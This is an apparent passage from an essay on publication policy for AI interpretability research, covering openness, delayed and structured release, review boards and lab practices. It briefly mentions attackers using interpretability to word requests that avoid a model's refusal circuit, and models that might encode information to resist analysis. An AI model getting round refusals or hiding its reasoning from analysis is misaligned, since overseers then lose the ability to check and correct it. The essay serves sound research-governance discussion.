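Barez and colleagues also defend openness. They accept that attackers can use interpretability to get around a model's safeguards, for example by writing requests that don't activate the circuit for refusing them. But they regard this as a problem for how developers deploy and evaluate systems, not a reason to restrict interpretability research. Openness lets independent researchers check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

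In one example from their survey, researchers explained in 2023 how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one. If the first team had shown its work only to a few trusted readers, these corrections might have taken much longer.

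However, Barez and colleagues mainly discuss attacks on existing models. Their reasons for openness also apply to results that could speed up progress in capabilities, but they do not compare the benefit of openness with the harm of stronger opaque models arriving sooner. They also make exceptions, advising researchers not to publish detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, and to work with a model's developers to fix a weakness before describing it.

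#### Choosing different research

Neel Nanda considered the choice of research more important than the decision to publish it. If publishing a result would do more harm than good, he thought, the researchers could probably have found a project with a clearer benefit for alignment. He also wanted people in the field to gain status by understanding models rigorously, and said he would be sad if they gained it by improving performance.

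Nanda opposed secrecy because interpretability was a young, difficult field that needed more people. Growth would bring in academics and others who were excited about capabilities, so he considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He would instead ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought indirect effects were too difficult to predict and that trying to do so would paralyse people.

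This test is easy to use but might miss important cases. Someone applying it in 2022 probably would not have stopped the paper on induction heads, which greatly improved understanding and proposed no new architecture.

Casper went further, concluding that it is often good to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Even secret work can leak, and others may copy it. But Bushnaq's view implies that if the understanding needed for alignment also makes models much stronger, avoiding all risky work means giving up the results that matter most. Researchers also can't always tell at the start of a project what they will find. Casper's advice works best for projects whose main intended result would be dangerous.

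### Forms of graded release

Researchers who decide against immediate full publication still have several options.

#### Trusted readers

The narrowest form of sharing that Hobbhahn and Chan describe is a private document for a small circle of people who would benefit from the research and can keep it confidential. This usually excludes newcomers to the field. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes a more formal system from cybersecurity, the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may share a document marked white with anyone, green with closely trusted people, amber only with those who need to know, and red with no one.

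Conjecture wrote its own policy partly to make collaboration between organisations easier, since people speak more freely once they agree on what they may repeat and to whom. It relied mostly on reputation to enforce the policy, and thought this was enough because alignment was a small field. Reputation would probably matter less to someone leaving the field.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of passing on the result within a year, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten readers and 64% with fifty. *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* also raises the concern that hardly any vetting could keep out a determined government. The secret might then reach only the most capable and dangerous organisations. Sharing work only within a trusted circle can still slow down commercial developers, the main concern in this debate,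 but it offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service. It also leaves most people unable to replicate the work.

#### Delay

Security researchers who find a serious flaw in a program usually tell its developers first, so that they can fix it before anyone publishes the details. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reported that several experts saw this as a model for other computer science research, in which researchers would delay publication until a countermeasure was ready. This approach suits an interpretability paper that reveals how to defeat a safeguard. It suits an architectural insight less well, because no patch can stop developers from using the insight to build stronger models, and a delay can only give safety researchers time to prepare.

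Wasil and colleagues propose a different rule called responsive release. Researchers write up a potentially dangerous finding, record the date and store the paper in an encrypted private archive. They publish it when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, or after a set time if they choose. The recorded date proves who found it first. The physicist Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century by publishing the law of springs as an anagram and revealing the solution later.

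This rule is attractive because researchers don't have to guess the chance of independent discovery. They wait to see whether it happens. But the rule works only if the other team publishes. If a company finds the same idea and uses it in secret, the archived paper stays private even though the harm has begun. Wasil and colleagues mention other problems: two teams may have to share the citations, someone must judge whether two findings are similar enough, and useful safety research may come out later. They suggest letting researchers appeal if they think the safety benefits justify earlier release.

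#### Results without methods

Researchers can also announce a finding but leave out the details needed to reproduce it. Wasil and colleagues describe how scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin published their finding without the toxin's genetic sequence. They gave the sequence to colleagues so that work on an antitoxin could begin quickly.

Withholding code is less effective when the idea itself is the valuable part. H3's designers needed only the description of what induction heads do, so withholding the original code would have made no difference to them. Competitors can learn that something works even from an announcement that omits the methods.

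Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives an example of poor protection. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they released it without the final piece of code that generates its replies. Users either couldn't get any text from the model or found substitute code online and had the whole system. Shevlane concludes that information about how to build something has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to use it well but not enough to misuse it.

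If a paper leaves out its methods, readers also cannot check whether the result is true. This is a serious drawback in interpretability, where later work has often shown earlier explanations to be incomplete.

#### Access through an interface

Structured access is Shevlane's term for letting people use a system under controlled conditions without giving them the means to modify or rebuild it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and can require logins, monitor use and withdraw access if a problem appears.

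Shevlane suggests two ways to study a model's internals under this arrangement. An outside researcher could upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He leaves open how much researchers could safely see. Data on individual neurons might reveal more about how to recreate a model than a broad summary of each layer.

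A laboratory could protect a model built on a new architecture by offering access only through an interface, but this would achieve little if it also published the architecture. Others could still distill the model by querying it, though limits on the number of queries would slow them down. Small laboratories may not be able to afford the servers and staff to run an interface.

Under structured access, researchers need the developer's permission to replicate results, which raises the objection that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane answers that governments could require companies to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, and that an independent organisation could host models from many developers. He also argues that open release shares power less widely than people assume, since each user can use the model freely but has no say in how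 others use it. His proposals would help, but as long as access is voluntary, a company can still choose critics who suit it.

#### Full release

Full release offers the best chance of replication and lets anyone build on the work, but it provides no protection and nobody can reverse it. Published material can also end up in the training data of future models, and Hobbhahn and Chan doubt that any filter would keep all of it out. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist known methods of analysis.

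The venue still affects who notices a paper. Hobbhahn and Chan judge that forums for alignment researchers reach fewer people than preprint servers and conferences. They think most machine learning researchers who read a widely publicised paper will care more about capabilities than alignment. Most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community. Publishing at a conference mainly adds new recruits and academic recognition, which matter to a young field and to its members' careers.

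However, anyone can read a public forum, even an obscure one, and work posted there can quickly reach a wide audience. Nanda's work on grokking spread widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

### Who should decide

Authors may be poor judges of their own results, since they want credit and may overestimate the work's importance. Hobbhahn and Chan advise anyone who is unsure to ask someone more senior. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories set up review boards, with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim most papers and exempt the harmless ones. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and at the rates of that time Wasil and colleagues expected a board to give full review to only three to ten major decisions. They also want researchers to contact the board before a project begins, when changing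 direction is easier.

A board can fail if its members expect retaliation for opposing a paper that the company's leaders want to publish. In most versions, the board only makes recommendations. Wasil and colleagues also suggest a questionnaire about risks, but warn that researchers may treat it as a formality and use it to justify a decision they have already made.

Several groups may have the same result and decide independently whether to publish it. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Researchers therefore have reason to consult others who know the result before publishing it.

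Waiting can be valuable because authors can still publish later. Suppose a result is equally likely to be harmless, with a value of +1, or harmful, with a value of −4. Publishing it immediately has an expected value of −1.5. Suppose also that a few months of private discussion would show which it is, and that the delay lowers the value of a harmless paper to 0.8. Waiting, then publishing only if the result is harmless, has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The benefit depends entirely on what the authors learn in the meantime. If they learn nothing, they will face the same decision several months later.

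### What laboratories released in 2025 and 2026

Companies have shared methods, tools and small models fairly freely. Anthropic researchers published a detailed account of circuit tracing in 2025, and the company released code for applying it to open models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Other examples are OpenAI's weight-sparse models, Guide Labs' paper on Steerling and Goodfire's work on probes as rewards.

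AI companies have been more guarded about their most valuable systems, as OpenAI's terms with its assessors show. A cautious publisher would recommend roughly the same approach, since results on small models carry little risk. But a company protecting its products would also act this way, so the pattern alone is not enough to establish the motive.

The best-known policy statements date from 2023 and concern capabilities more than interpretability. Anthropic said that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A rule like that would not cover an interpretability paper that helps capability indirectly, such as Anthropic's own induction-head study. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training method from its report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

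### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A laboratory can have good safety reasons for keeping a result private and still profit from doing so. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that a laboratory may hold back a safety result because it would improve capabilities in general, but then use the improvement in its own systems. Others might hide a safety technique they consider too expensive to adopt, to avoid criticism for not using it. A laboratory may also prefer not to publicise a safety problem it can't solve.

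If a laboratory withholds a technique from everyone, including the teams that build its own models, it gives up any commercial benefit, so outsiders have good reason to believe that its motive is safety. If it withholds the technique from rivals but uses it in its next model, it only prevents the capability gain from spreading. That may still be useful if the laboratory is unusually careful, but it also gives the laboratory a competitive advantage. Hiding an unsolved problem or an affordable safety technique has no such justification, because other developers could use the information to make their systems safer.

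Another sign is whether a company will share the result privately with safety researchers at its competitors. This would reduce the company's advantage without making the result public. In a comment, the post's author suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, might provide a channel for this. The Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement between leading laboratories. Since the full text is not public, the author could not tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.
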